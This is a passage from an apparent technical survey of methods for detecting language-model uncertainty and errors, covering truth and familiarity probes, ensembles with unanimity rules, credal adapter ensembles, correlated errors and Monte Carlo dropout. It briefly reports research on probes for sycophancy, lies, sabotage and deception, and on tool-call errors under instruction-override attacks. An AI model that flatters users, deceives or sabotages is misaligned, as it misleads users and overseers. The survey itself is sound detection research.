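The main measure in these tests is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. When sAwMIL had to classify every new statement from the dataset it was trained on, its average MCC was 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicines and 0.87 for words. Asking the models to choose between true, false and neither worked much worse, with MCCs ranging from 0 to 0.82 on cities and never exceeding 0.35 on words.

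The third category explains more of this success than the elaborate training does. An ordinary three-way SVM that used only the last token had an average MCC of 0.82 on medicines and 0.89 on words, slightly better than sAwMIL when both had to classify every statement. The next table gives the average MCC when a probe trained on one dataset classified statements from the other two.

| Trained on | sAwMIL, may abstain | sAwMIL, every statement | Three-way SVM, last token | Two-way mean difference, last token |
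|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Medical indications | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Word definitions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Much of sAwMIL's lead over the three-way SVM comes from leaving out the statements on which it abstains. Its own advantage is that it doesn't need anyone to mark the token to examine. With every token as input, the SVM's transfer scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's stayed the same. This makes sAwMIL useful in running text, where a system may not know exactly where a claim ends.

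A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the activation at the last token before the answer, such as "in" in "The city of Riga is in". They moved it along the truth direction, then the opposite way, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer and of random tokens of the same length. The effect specific to the correct answer is

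(Δ⁺correct − Δ⁻correct) − (Δ⁺random − Δ⁻random)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes after moving each way. Subtracting the random tokens matters because a large push may disturb every probability at once. With the strongest push, sAwMIL's direction had a significant effect in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. A two-way probe that accounts separately for negation managed 40, and the simple mean-difference probe 24. An effect in either direction counted.

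These experiments used only the is-true direction, so they give no evidence that models use whatever the is-neither detector finds.

The researchers also conclude that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites inside the models, because the is-true and is-false directions do not point exactly opposite ways. Part of this result could come from the design of the detectors, since both have to exclude statements about invented names and so can learn to favour familiar names. That shared component would keep the two directions from being exact opposites even if truth and falsehood lay on a single line.

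### Doubt about a fact, or an unfamiliar name?

sAwMIL's central claim is that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false, for statements that their knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. But every "neither" statement contains invented names and every other statement contains real ones. The is-neither detector could succeed by recognising unfamiliar words.

Models of this size can hardly know the uses of every drug in a professional database, so a detector of missing knowledge should classify a fair number of real medical statements as neither true nor false. In the paper's results, across all models and datasets, sAwMIL classified 94% to 100% of the invented statements as neither, but at most 4% of the real ones. When it misclassified real statements, it mostly gave them the opposite label. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it labeled 12% of the true medical statements as false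 and almost none as neither.

The training labels mark every real statement as true or false, whether or not the model knows the answer, so the detector learns to keep real names out of the "neither" category. It may instead abstain on some real facts that the model doubts. It abstained on between 6% and 35% of the real medical statements, depending on the model and on whether the statements were true. Still, these results suggest that the detector is more likely picking up unfamiliar names than the model's doubt.

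*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six ways to distinguish real from fake names inside a model. One uses the vector that represents the name before the first layer processes it. This vector is shorter for unknown names, so a probe could separate real from fake names without using any of the model's later processing.

A better control uses real names that a model is unlikely to know. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model began to answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its activity was in a small share of its internal units. This measure separated famous from obscure real names with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, about as well as it separated famous from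 invented ones. The models therefore carry a signal of familiarity that is not just a reaction to odd spellings.

Models could still give wrong answers about familiar names. The smallest model distinguished famous from unfamiliar athletes almost perfectly, but under strict marking it was consistently correct about none of the 42 famous ones. The largest was consistently correct about 19. Brzezinka also tried to separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with inconsistent results. A linear probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but in one case a probe did worse than a baseline computed from shuffled labels. Semantic entropy, which was weaker at detecting unfamiliar names, scored up to 0.87 on this task.

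A model may be especially likely to make an error when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. Brzezinka cites 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced "known answer" features inside a model and found that it hallucinates when they misfire. A familiarity probe should therefore help with Brenda Johnston's birthplace but not with Barack Obama's.

Even so, a familiarity probe could be useful. The Polish models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and declined only twice. A system that checked the probe first could have withheld many of these answers.

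Familiarity also matters within the "neither" category. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. A model may have learned a lot about Bikini Bottom, but the statement is not true of the real world.

They then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained sAwMIL, and counted how many real truths it no longer recognised. In another version, they put 100 fictional or invented statements into the prompt and asked the model to judge real facts. Across 21 models, invented statements generally disrupted these judgements more than fictional ones did, particularly in the prompt version, where models often stopped accepting more than half of the facts they had previously judged true. "Neither"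 is therefore a poor substitute for "unsure", because it covers both things the model has never encountered and things it recognises as fiction.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model sometimes gives one answer while a probe on its activations supports another. For example, asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model may favour "yes" while the probe favours "no". Such a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and conceals it.

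*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, with three sets of questions and claims. It compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe. The probes were more accurate in every case, but the margin varied greatly. For GPT-J, accuracy was 61.8% from the model's own probabilities and 62.5% from the probe on general yes-or-no questions, 84.1% and 88.6% on science questions, and 50.4% and 71.0% on written claims.

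Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. For example, the model might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives the right one 0.55. The probe is counted as correct, but it gives the right answer only slight support, and its main advantage in such cases is better calibration. On other questions, the probe was unsure and the model was confidently right. On two of the three question sets, the probe and the model were rarely both confident when they disagreed. Such disagreements were more common on the written claims, but the probe also made many errors there.

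A weighted average of the probe's probability and the probability from the model's answer was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, and reached 90.5% accuracy on science questions with GPT-J. Each probability must therefore contain some information that the other lacks. The improvement would be hard to explain if the probe were reading the model's real belief and the model were only concealing that belief in its answer.

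Part of the probe's advantage also came from training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and by 4.0 on the written claims, but trailed it by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the gap between what a model's activations contain and what its answers show may be larger in newer ones. Still, when a probe contradicts an answer, it is safer to assume at first that the model's support for the answer is weak.

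### Learning from the model's own uncertainty

Researchers can train a probe without human labels. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict from a model's activations how much its answers would vary in meaning. To create the training labels, a researcher samples several answers to each question and computes their semantic entropy. Once trained, the probe needs only a single pass through the model.

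These labels avoid the problem with Bissau because they record how much the model's answers vary, regardless of which answer is correct. However, a probe trained on them, like semantic entropy itself, misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may catch these errors, as the classifier in the comparison by Tan and colleagues often did.

Uncertainty heads are larger classifiers than simple probes. Developers leave the language model unchanged and train a small attached neural network to predict from the model's internal signals which statements will be wrong. A head can combine information from several tokens or layers, so it is more flexible than a single weighted sum. It can also more easily learn peculiarities of its training data, so, like a simple probe, it needs testing on other material.

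### Where probes fail

Probes most often fail on statements of a different kind from those they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in the sAwMIL study. Each probe was nearly perfect on new examples from its own dataset, with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes also transferred well between five types of truth. But a probe trained on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth, failed on those five types. Another, trained on a set of lies called "expectation-inverted", had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.72, but people would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that they should reverse them.

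A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so broad training data helps. But the probe may still do poorly on kinds of statements that the data left out.

Post-training can also change how well probes transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred less well between sycophancy and other kinds of truth in chat models than in base models. But sAwMIL, which dealt only with simple factual statements, transferred better in chat models, with an average MCC of 0.77 compared with 0.68 in base models. Developers therefore cannot assume that a probe will work better or worse after post-training, and have to test it again.

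Even a small change in the prompt can reduce a probe's accuracy. Brzezinka asked models "Who is...?" about people and "What is...?" about cities, and familiarity probes trained on people were less accurate on cities. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for cities and writers, transfer to cities was almost perfect again. The earlier probes had evidently learned the form of the question as well as familiarity.

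Combined results can hide this kind of dependence. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of whether answers are supported by their source material, a probe scored 0.894 with all tasks pooled but averaged 0.859 when each task was scored separately. Errors were more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe could raise its pooled score just by identifying the task.

That study also checks models whose activations are unavailable by running their finished text through a second, open model, the observer, and applying a probe to the observer's activations. On a new set of questions, such probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94, so they still ranked most answers usefully. But the standard threshold, already poorly placed, fitted these questions even less well, and a system would have needed a new one to decide which answers to release. The method can detect signs of an error in the text, but it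 cannot show what information the original model had.

Probes can do worse than much simpler signals when a model acts instead of answering questions. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested three models that used software tools for office work, banking, travel and messaging. They trained probes on ordinary runs, then tested whether the probes could detect incorrect tool calls in ordinary runs and during three kinds of attack. They compared the probes with the average entropy of the tokens in each tool call.

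Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition. Under an attack that tried to override the system's instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.575 and entropy scored 0.782, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For Qwen2.5-14B under the same attack, the scores were 0.431 and 0.758, a significant difference. The 14B probe did worse than guessing, so a system that relied on it would have tended to approve wrong calls and stop correct ones.

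The attacks do not explain the whole gap, because even in ordinary runs the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.621 and entropy scored 0.799. The test also put the probes at a disadvantage. Bhandari and Lingthep had only 1,027 ordinary training records across the three models, and they used activations from the final layer, although middle layers worked better in the sAwMIL experiments. The probes also had to classify each call before the model had written it, while entropy was calculated from the tokens of the finished call. A better probe might have closed the gap, but the result shows that probes should be compared with token entropy wherever the service provides token probabilities.

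## Ensembles that accept a statement only when their members agree

A single classifier can be confidently wrong about a statement, and its score doesn't show when this has happened. An ensemble reduces this risk by having several classifiers or models judge the same statement. The members can be probes on one language model, versions of that model fine-tuned in different ways, or separate models from different companies. Under the unanimity rule, the system accepts a statement only if every member accepts it, and otherwise treats the model as unsure.

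### What unanimity gains and what it costs

Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts 10% of the statements that the model's knowledge does not support. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five accept the same unsupported statement is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if half of each classifier's errors have a common cause, such as a phrase that all five learned to treat as a sign of truth, all five wrongly accept the same 5% of unsupported statements. The ensemble then accepts at least 5,000 in 100,000, and adding more classifiers that make the same errors doesn't lower this number.

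Each classifier has an error rate of 10% in both cases, so testing them one at a time can't show how well unanimity will work. The developer has to count how often they are wrong together.

Requiring unanimity also rejects good statements. If each classifier accepts 90% of the statements that the model positively believes, again independently, all five accept only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Requiring four votes out of five would raise this to 92%, but the ensemble would then accept about 46 in 100,000 unsupported statements instead of one. When the members' errors are correlated, the ensemble rejects fewer good statements, because its members tend to reject the same ones. Five identical members would accept 90% of believed statements and 10% of unsupported ones, the same as a single classifier.

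### The lowest score or the average

When the members return scores, unanimity at a threshold of 0.8 means that every score must be at least 0.8. Many ensembles average the scores instead, which can accept a statement even when one member gives it a low score. For example, five members might give one statement four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.30, for an average of 0.852, and give another statement 0.85 each. A threshold of 0.8 on the average accepts both statements, but the same threshold on the lowest score rejects the first.

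Whether that is an improvement depends on why the fifth member disagrees. It may be the only one trained on negated sentences and so the only one to detect a "not". It may also be a poor classifier, in which case using the lowest score means the worst member determines the result. Averaging is safer when members are noisy. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, trains one probe on each of six layers and averages their scores. It excludes a layer only if the probe there has barely learned anything, and all six layers passed that test.

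The lowest score also tends to fall as the ensemble grows, since adding a member can lower it but never raise it. A threshold chosen for five members is therefore too strict for ten.

### Separating shared doubt from disagreement

Entropy can show how much of an ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement. Let p_m be the probabilities that member m gives to the possible answers, M the number of members and p̄ the average of their probabilities. Then

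H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the members. D is their disagreement, also called mutual information, and is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

If three members are asked to name a city on the Danube and each gives Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade a probability of one third, the total uncertainty is 1.58 bits. The expected entropy is also 1.58 bits, so disagreement is zero. If they are then asked where Brenda Johnston was born, and one is certain of Portland, another of Seattle and the third of Denver, the averaged probabilities are again one third each, so the total is still 1.58 bits. But no member is uncertain, so the expected entropy is zero and all 1.58 bits are disagreement.

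The same split distinguishes the two sets of scores above, even though their total uncertainty is almost equal. Five scores of 0.85 have a total uncertainty of about 0.61 bits, none of it from disagreement. Four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.30 have a total of about 0.60 bits, of which 0.36 bits come from disagreement.

Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which is correct for these two questions. This interpretation fails if all the members lack the same information and make the same predictions. If three members each gave the three cities equal probability as Brenda Johnston's birthplace, there would be no disagreement, and the formula would count the missing fact as aleatoric uncertainty. If all three gave Portland a probability of 1, both terms would be zero whether or not she was born there.

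When the members of an ensemble are probes trained on the same language model, they disagree mainly where their training examples leave the boundary between true and false unclear. Their disagreement is therefore evidence about the probes, and only indirectly about the language model's knowledge. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) computes a distribution over possible probes instead of training a few. This separates two reasons for a score of 0.5. The plausible probes may give very different scores, in which case the method needs more examples, or they may all score the statement near 0.5, in which case the concept itself is unclear to the model.

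One can also estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a 2024 method that repeats a question to the model and adds its earlier answers to the prompt. The statistical dependence between the answers gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

### Credal language models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built an ensemble that bases its decision on the range of its members' probabilities. "Credal" comes from "credal set", a set of probability distributions that all remain plausible.

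The members are LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights while the original ones stay fixed. Manchingal and colleagues trained five adapters for each combination of model and training dataset, at about one GPU-hour per adapter. The adapters learned from different random resamples of the same data. They also differed in size, in learning rate and in which parts of the network they modified. The system then takes three steps:

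1. Each adapter gives a probability to every candidate answer.
2. The lowest of the five probabilities becomes the answer's lower probability, and the highest becomes its upper probability.
3. The system commits to an answer if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no rival beats in this way.

Suppose the adapters give David Fincher probabilities between 0.72 and 0.95 as the director of *Fight Club*, and give no other director more than 0.20. The system returns only Fincher, because 0.72 is greater than 0.20. For Brenda Johnston's birthplace, suppose they give Portland between 0.35 and 0.80 and Seattle between 0.10 and 0.45. The system returns both cities, because 0.35 is less than 0.45.

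It would do so even if all five adapters ranked Portland first. One adapter might give Portland 0.35 and Seattle 0.10, and another might give them 0.50 and 0.45. The rule compares the lowest value for Portland with the highest value for Seattle, even though they come from different adapters. This makes it stricter than a unanimous vote for the top answer.

Differences in wording complicate open-ended answers. In an example from the paper, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what they make for the festival. The table gives the probabilities from the five adapters of Llama-3.1-8B.

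| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.029 | 0.938 |
| First token "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.847 |
| Complete answers meaning special food | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.776 | 0.797 | 0.776 | 1.000 |

The system can't commit to an answer by comparing first tokens, because the adapters differ on capitalization. So it also generates complete answers, and groups two of them only if all five adapters classify them as having the same meaning. Here the search produced five differently worded answers with the same meaning, and the system added up their probabilities separately for each adapter.

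Each adapter also assigns some probability to answers that the search did not generate, at most 0.224 in this case. The system counts this remainder towards the upper probability of every meaning, and commits only if the leading meaning's lower probability is at least as large as the largest remainder. Here that lower probability was 0.776, so the system committed, and its answer was correct.

### What the credal results isolate

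The main test used CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. With Gemma-2-9B, the system committed to an answer on 47.6% of 250 questions and was right on 96% of those, although its leading answer was right on only 78% of all the questions. Manchingal and colleagues then replaced each passage with one that did not support an answer, without adjusting any threshold. The system committed to an answer on 3.6% of the questions, or nine, and got three of those right.

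The rule acts much like a threshold of 0.5 on the lower probability, and the two made the same decision on all but nine of 2,250 questions. A developer may want a different threshold if errors do more harm than abstentions.

The rule also abstains for reasons unrelated to what the models know. On TriviaQA questions with a supporting passage, the Gemma ensemble committed to an answer on 1.2%, although its leading answer was right on 83%. The adapters formatted their answers differently, so on average 78% of their probability was on answers that the search never generated.

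To find out how much the credal rule contributes, Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of the same five adapters and used the entropy of the average as a score. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Original model, entropy | Adapters averaged, entropy | Credal lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
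| TriviaQA with passage | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.833 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.866 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.830 |

The credal score is clearly better than averaging on two sets and practically equal to it on the other three. Much of its advantage over the original model probably comes from fine-tuning. A single adapter, tested with random variations of its weights, scored between 0.79 and 0.93, never more than 0.05 below the credal score.

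The credal score has a larger advantage in detecting replaced passages, at least for Gemma. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the entropy of the averaged adapters. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, scores from the averaged adapters did slightly better on both passage-based sets. Averaging also reproduces most of the fall in commitment on CoQA. When the threshold was set so that the same share of the original questions was answered, the averaged Gemma adapters answered about 8% of those with replaced passages, twice the credal rate but far below 47.6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using several adapters, and the credal rule adds a smaller, less consistent improvement.

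It is also slow. The search took 7 to 12 seconds per CoQA question, and grouping the answers took another 5 to 12 seconds. Semantic entropy with 16 samples took 2 to 3 seconds on the same hardware.

Agreement does not indicate safety either. Manchingal and colleagues gave the ensembles 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions. The Gemma ensemble committed to an answer on 97% of the harmful requests and 38% of the ordinary ones, and the other two models also committed more often on harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests were refusals, because safety training had made refusing the obvious reply for every adapter. The rule worked correctly, but a system that treated high agreement as a sign that a request was harmless would mislabel harmful requests as harmless more often than it would correctly label ordinary ones. Adapters that had all learned to comply with harmful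 requests could agree just as strongly.

### Making the members differ

Copies of one classifier always agree, so requiring agreement helps only if the members make mistakes on different statements. The easiest way to get such members is to train the same kind of probe on different samples of data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes for toxic language, each on a different set of 500 comments. The average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

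Probes with different weights can still make the same errors. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a post re-examining Burns's method for finding truth directions without labels, trained a series of probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy hardly declined over the first 20. But deleting a single direction from the activations, the average difference between those for true and false statements, reduced new probes to chance accuracy. The 20 probes had evidently used the same information in different ways. In a reply to the post, one of the method's developers asked whether the probes also sorted statements into the same two groups. If they did, agreement among all 20 would be little more informative than the output of one.

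Retraining a probe with a new random seed changes even less. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that results varied more between seeds as the test material became less familiar, but that performance declined in the same pattern for every seed.

Researchers can also train probes to differ. *Truth Forest* (2023) penalised truth probes for pointing in similar directions, and the less two probes overlapped in direction, the fewer true statements they both recognised. This helps in *Truth Forest*, which uses several directions to steer a model towards true answers, but it would be a drawback in an ensemble that requires unanimity, which would reject any statement that only one probe recognised as true.

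Training each probe on a different task has a similar problem. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most probes from different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, and only closely aligned ones worked on each other's tasks. In an ensemble with one probe per task, most members would be judging statements from tasks they weren't trained on, so their disagreement would be weak evidence about the statement. According to the paper, an earlier ensemble of hallucination probes, which read the model's attention patterns, also failed on new datasets, even after training on two tasks.

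Giving each member a different layer to read takes almost no extra computation. But each layer computes its values from the layer before it, so a falsehood the model has stored may look like a fact in all of them.

A mixture-of-experts model already contains something like an ensemble. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measure how similar the active experts' outputs are and treat low similarity as a form of disagreement. Their detector had an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers, but it combines this measure with several others, so the result is not evidence that expert disagreement works by itself.

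Separate language models differ more, but the system has to run each one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The average correlation between two members' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

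A developer choosing members can measure how often two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of the two models is wrong and computes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 30 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the share is 0.4. A lower share means that requiring the two models to agree catches more of their errors.

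Another approach is to train the members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method called Agree to Disagree, which rewards members for fitting the labelled examples and for disagreeing on unfamiliar, unlabelled ones. Too much disagreement would make the ensemble reject everything, so *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) aims for members that agree on familiar inputs and disagree only on new ones. Applying this to truth probes would mean training them on simple facts and rewarding disagreement on, say, medical claims or fiction. Researchers developed these objectives for general classifiers, and none of the truth-probe studies above tests a rule that requires every probe to agree, so it is an open question whether such an ensemble would beat a single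 well-trained probe.

### Letting weak members abstain

If all members must agree, a member with no knowledge of a subject can still block a statement. Excluding that member would reduce unnecessary abstentions, and a variant of a classic voting theorem describes when doing so is justified.

The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, applies to votes between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, approaching 100%. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 84% with five.

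*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the theorem to voters that may abstain. Each voter first answers practice questions and learns which answers were right. It then computes the probability that it is right more than half the time, and votes on the final question only if this probability exceeds a threshold. For example, a voter that starts without any information and gets three of five practice questions right computes a probability of about 0.66, so it would vote at a threshold of 0.5 but abstain at 0.75. Karge proves a lower bound on the chance that the majority of those who vote is right, and checks it in simulations.

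The practice record covers a type of question, so a model with a good record on birthplaces would still vote on Brenda Johnston's even if it did not know where she was born. The method therefore works best for selecting members and does not replace a confidence score for each statement. The proof also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, which is rarely true of language models.

### Errors that all members share

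Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine language models from seven families were from independence. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

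n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of members and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The 21 members in *SynthAVE* were also worth about 2.6 votes, though that panel still beat each of its members.

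How often all members are wrong together is the more direct measure for unanimity. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A unanimity rule would have caught 22 of these, because the models split between the two wrong answers, but not the other 29, where they all gave the same wrong answer.

The nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote on all the pairs. But nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. People also disagree on many of the pairs, which could explain some of the shared errors, but Kohli estimates that this difficulty accounts for only a small part of the panel's shortfall. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the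 shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

Models most likely make the same mistakes because they share training data. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so all of them can learn the same popular misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that their errors were more alike.

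Shared data limits ensembles of probes in the same way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained on examples in which the true answer is always the one the instructions call for. Such a probe may learn to detect either truth or what the instructions call for, and neither the training data nor test data of the same kind can show which. Five such probes could agree perfectly while all detecting what the instructions call for. Telling the two apart requires examples in which they differ, such as ones where the instructions call for a false answer.

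*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to use such examples. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on new inputs, then uses a few new labels to choose the right one. In tests on images and text, this helped classifiers handle unfamiliar data. With truth probes, one member might learn truth and another obedience, and a few labelled cases would show which was which. This drops the requirement that members agree, and instead uses their disagreement to identify a single good member.

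Repeated samples from one model are the extreme case of ensemble members that share training. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each question in a medical exam set. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

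More votes from the same model would not reveal these errors, so the researchers looked for evidence outside it. They retrieved medical documents that might contradict the unanimous answer and had the model answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Across their tests, 14% to 27% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of correct ones. The test therefore adds information to the original vote, but it misses most of the errors. Because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones, withholding every answer that changed could also remove about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

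## Dropout and random noise as tests of confidence

An ensemble needs several trained members, but a single network can also give varied answers if dropout randomly switches off some of its units while it runs, or if random noise is added to its activations or weights. If a small disturbance of this kind changes an answer, the model was probably unsure of it.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. Each time the network processes a training example, the software sets the values of randomly chosen units, often 10% of them, to zero. This keeps units from relying too heavily on one another, so the network is less likely to memorize its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. After training, developers normally switch dropout off, so the network always computes the same output for a given input.

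Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The system runs the same input through the network T times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and records the outputs p₁ to p_T. It then computes their mean and their spread:

p̄ = (1/T) Σ p_t

σ = √[(1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)²]

Suppose a classifier scores two statements five times each, with different units dropped on each pass. The first gets 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and the second gets 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30. Both have a mean of 0.70, but the standard deviation is 0.014 for the first and 0.27 for the second. A threshold of 0.6 on the mean accepts both. If the system also requires a standard deviation below 0.1, it rejects the second, whose score depends heavily on which units are on. The entropy split used for ensembles also works here if each pass is treated as a member of the ensemble.

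More passes make the mean more precise, because its random error is about σ/√T. For the second statement, 20 passes would give an error of about 0.06. More passes would not reduce σ, which depends on the network and the statement.

### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reason to treat this spread as uncertainty about the network's weights. In Bayesian statistics, the training data do not single out one set of weights ω. They make some sets more probable than others, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them:

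p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replaced the posterior p(ω | data) with a simpler distribution q(ω), in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, which has the same effect as switching off units. They showed that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights in effect fits q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Each pass with dropout then uses weights drawn at random from q, and the average of T passes approximates the integral.

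They illustrated this with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For dates far outside the training data, a network with dropout off confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout on, the prediction was still implausible, but its wide spread indicated that the network was unsure.

A true posterior should narrow as data accumulate. If a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses, its probability of heads could easily be 0.4 or 0.8, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses it is almost certainly close to 0.6. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the spread from dropout need not shrink with more data. If a developer fixes the dropout rate in advance and then duplicates every training example, the average loss that training minimizes stays the same, so the best weights and the spread do too.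 Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. They also note that a variant called concrete dropout tunes the rate from the data, which improves the approximation to the posterior but does not guarantee how close it gets.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) found that the Bayesian interpretation can rest on improper priors, starting distributions whose probabilities do not add up to one, and that these can leave the posterior undefined. Measured uncertainty can also shrink when it should grow. In experiments with image classifiers, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large networks, and sometimes when there was little training data, with both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles.

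The spread can still be larger for wrong answers than for right ones, which is enough to help detect errors. But a spread of 0.1 doesn't represent a fixed amount of doubt, and a larger network may have a smaller spread without being more accurate. Developers therefore can't rely on the theory to interpret the spread, and have to test it on answers they have already marked right or wrong.

### Dropout in a small classifier

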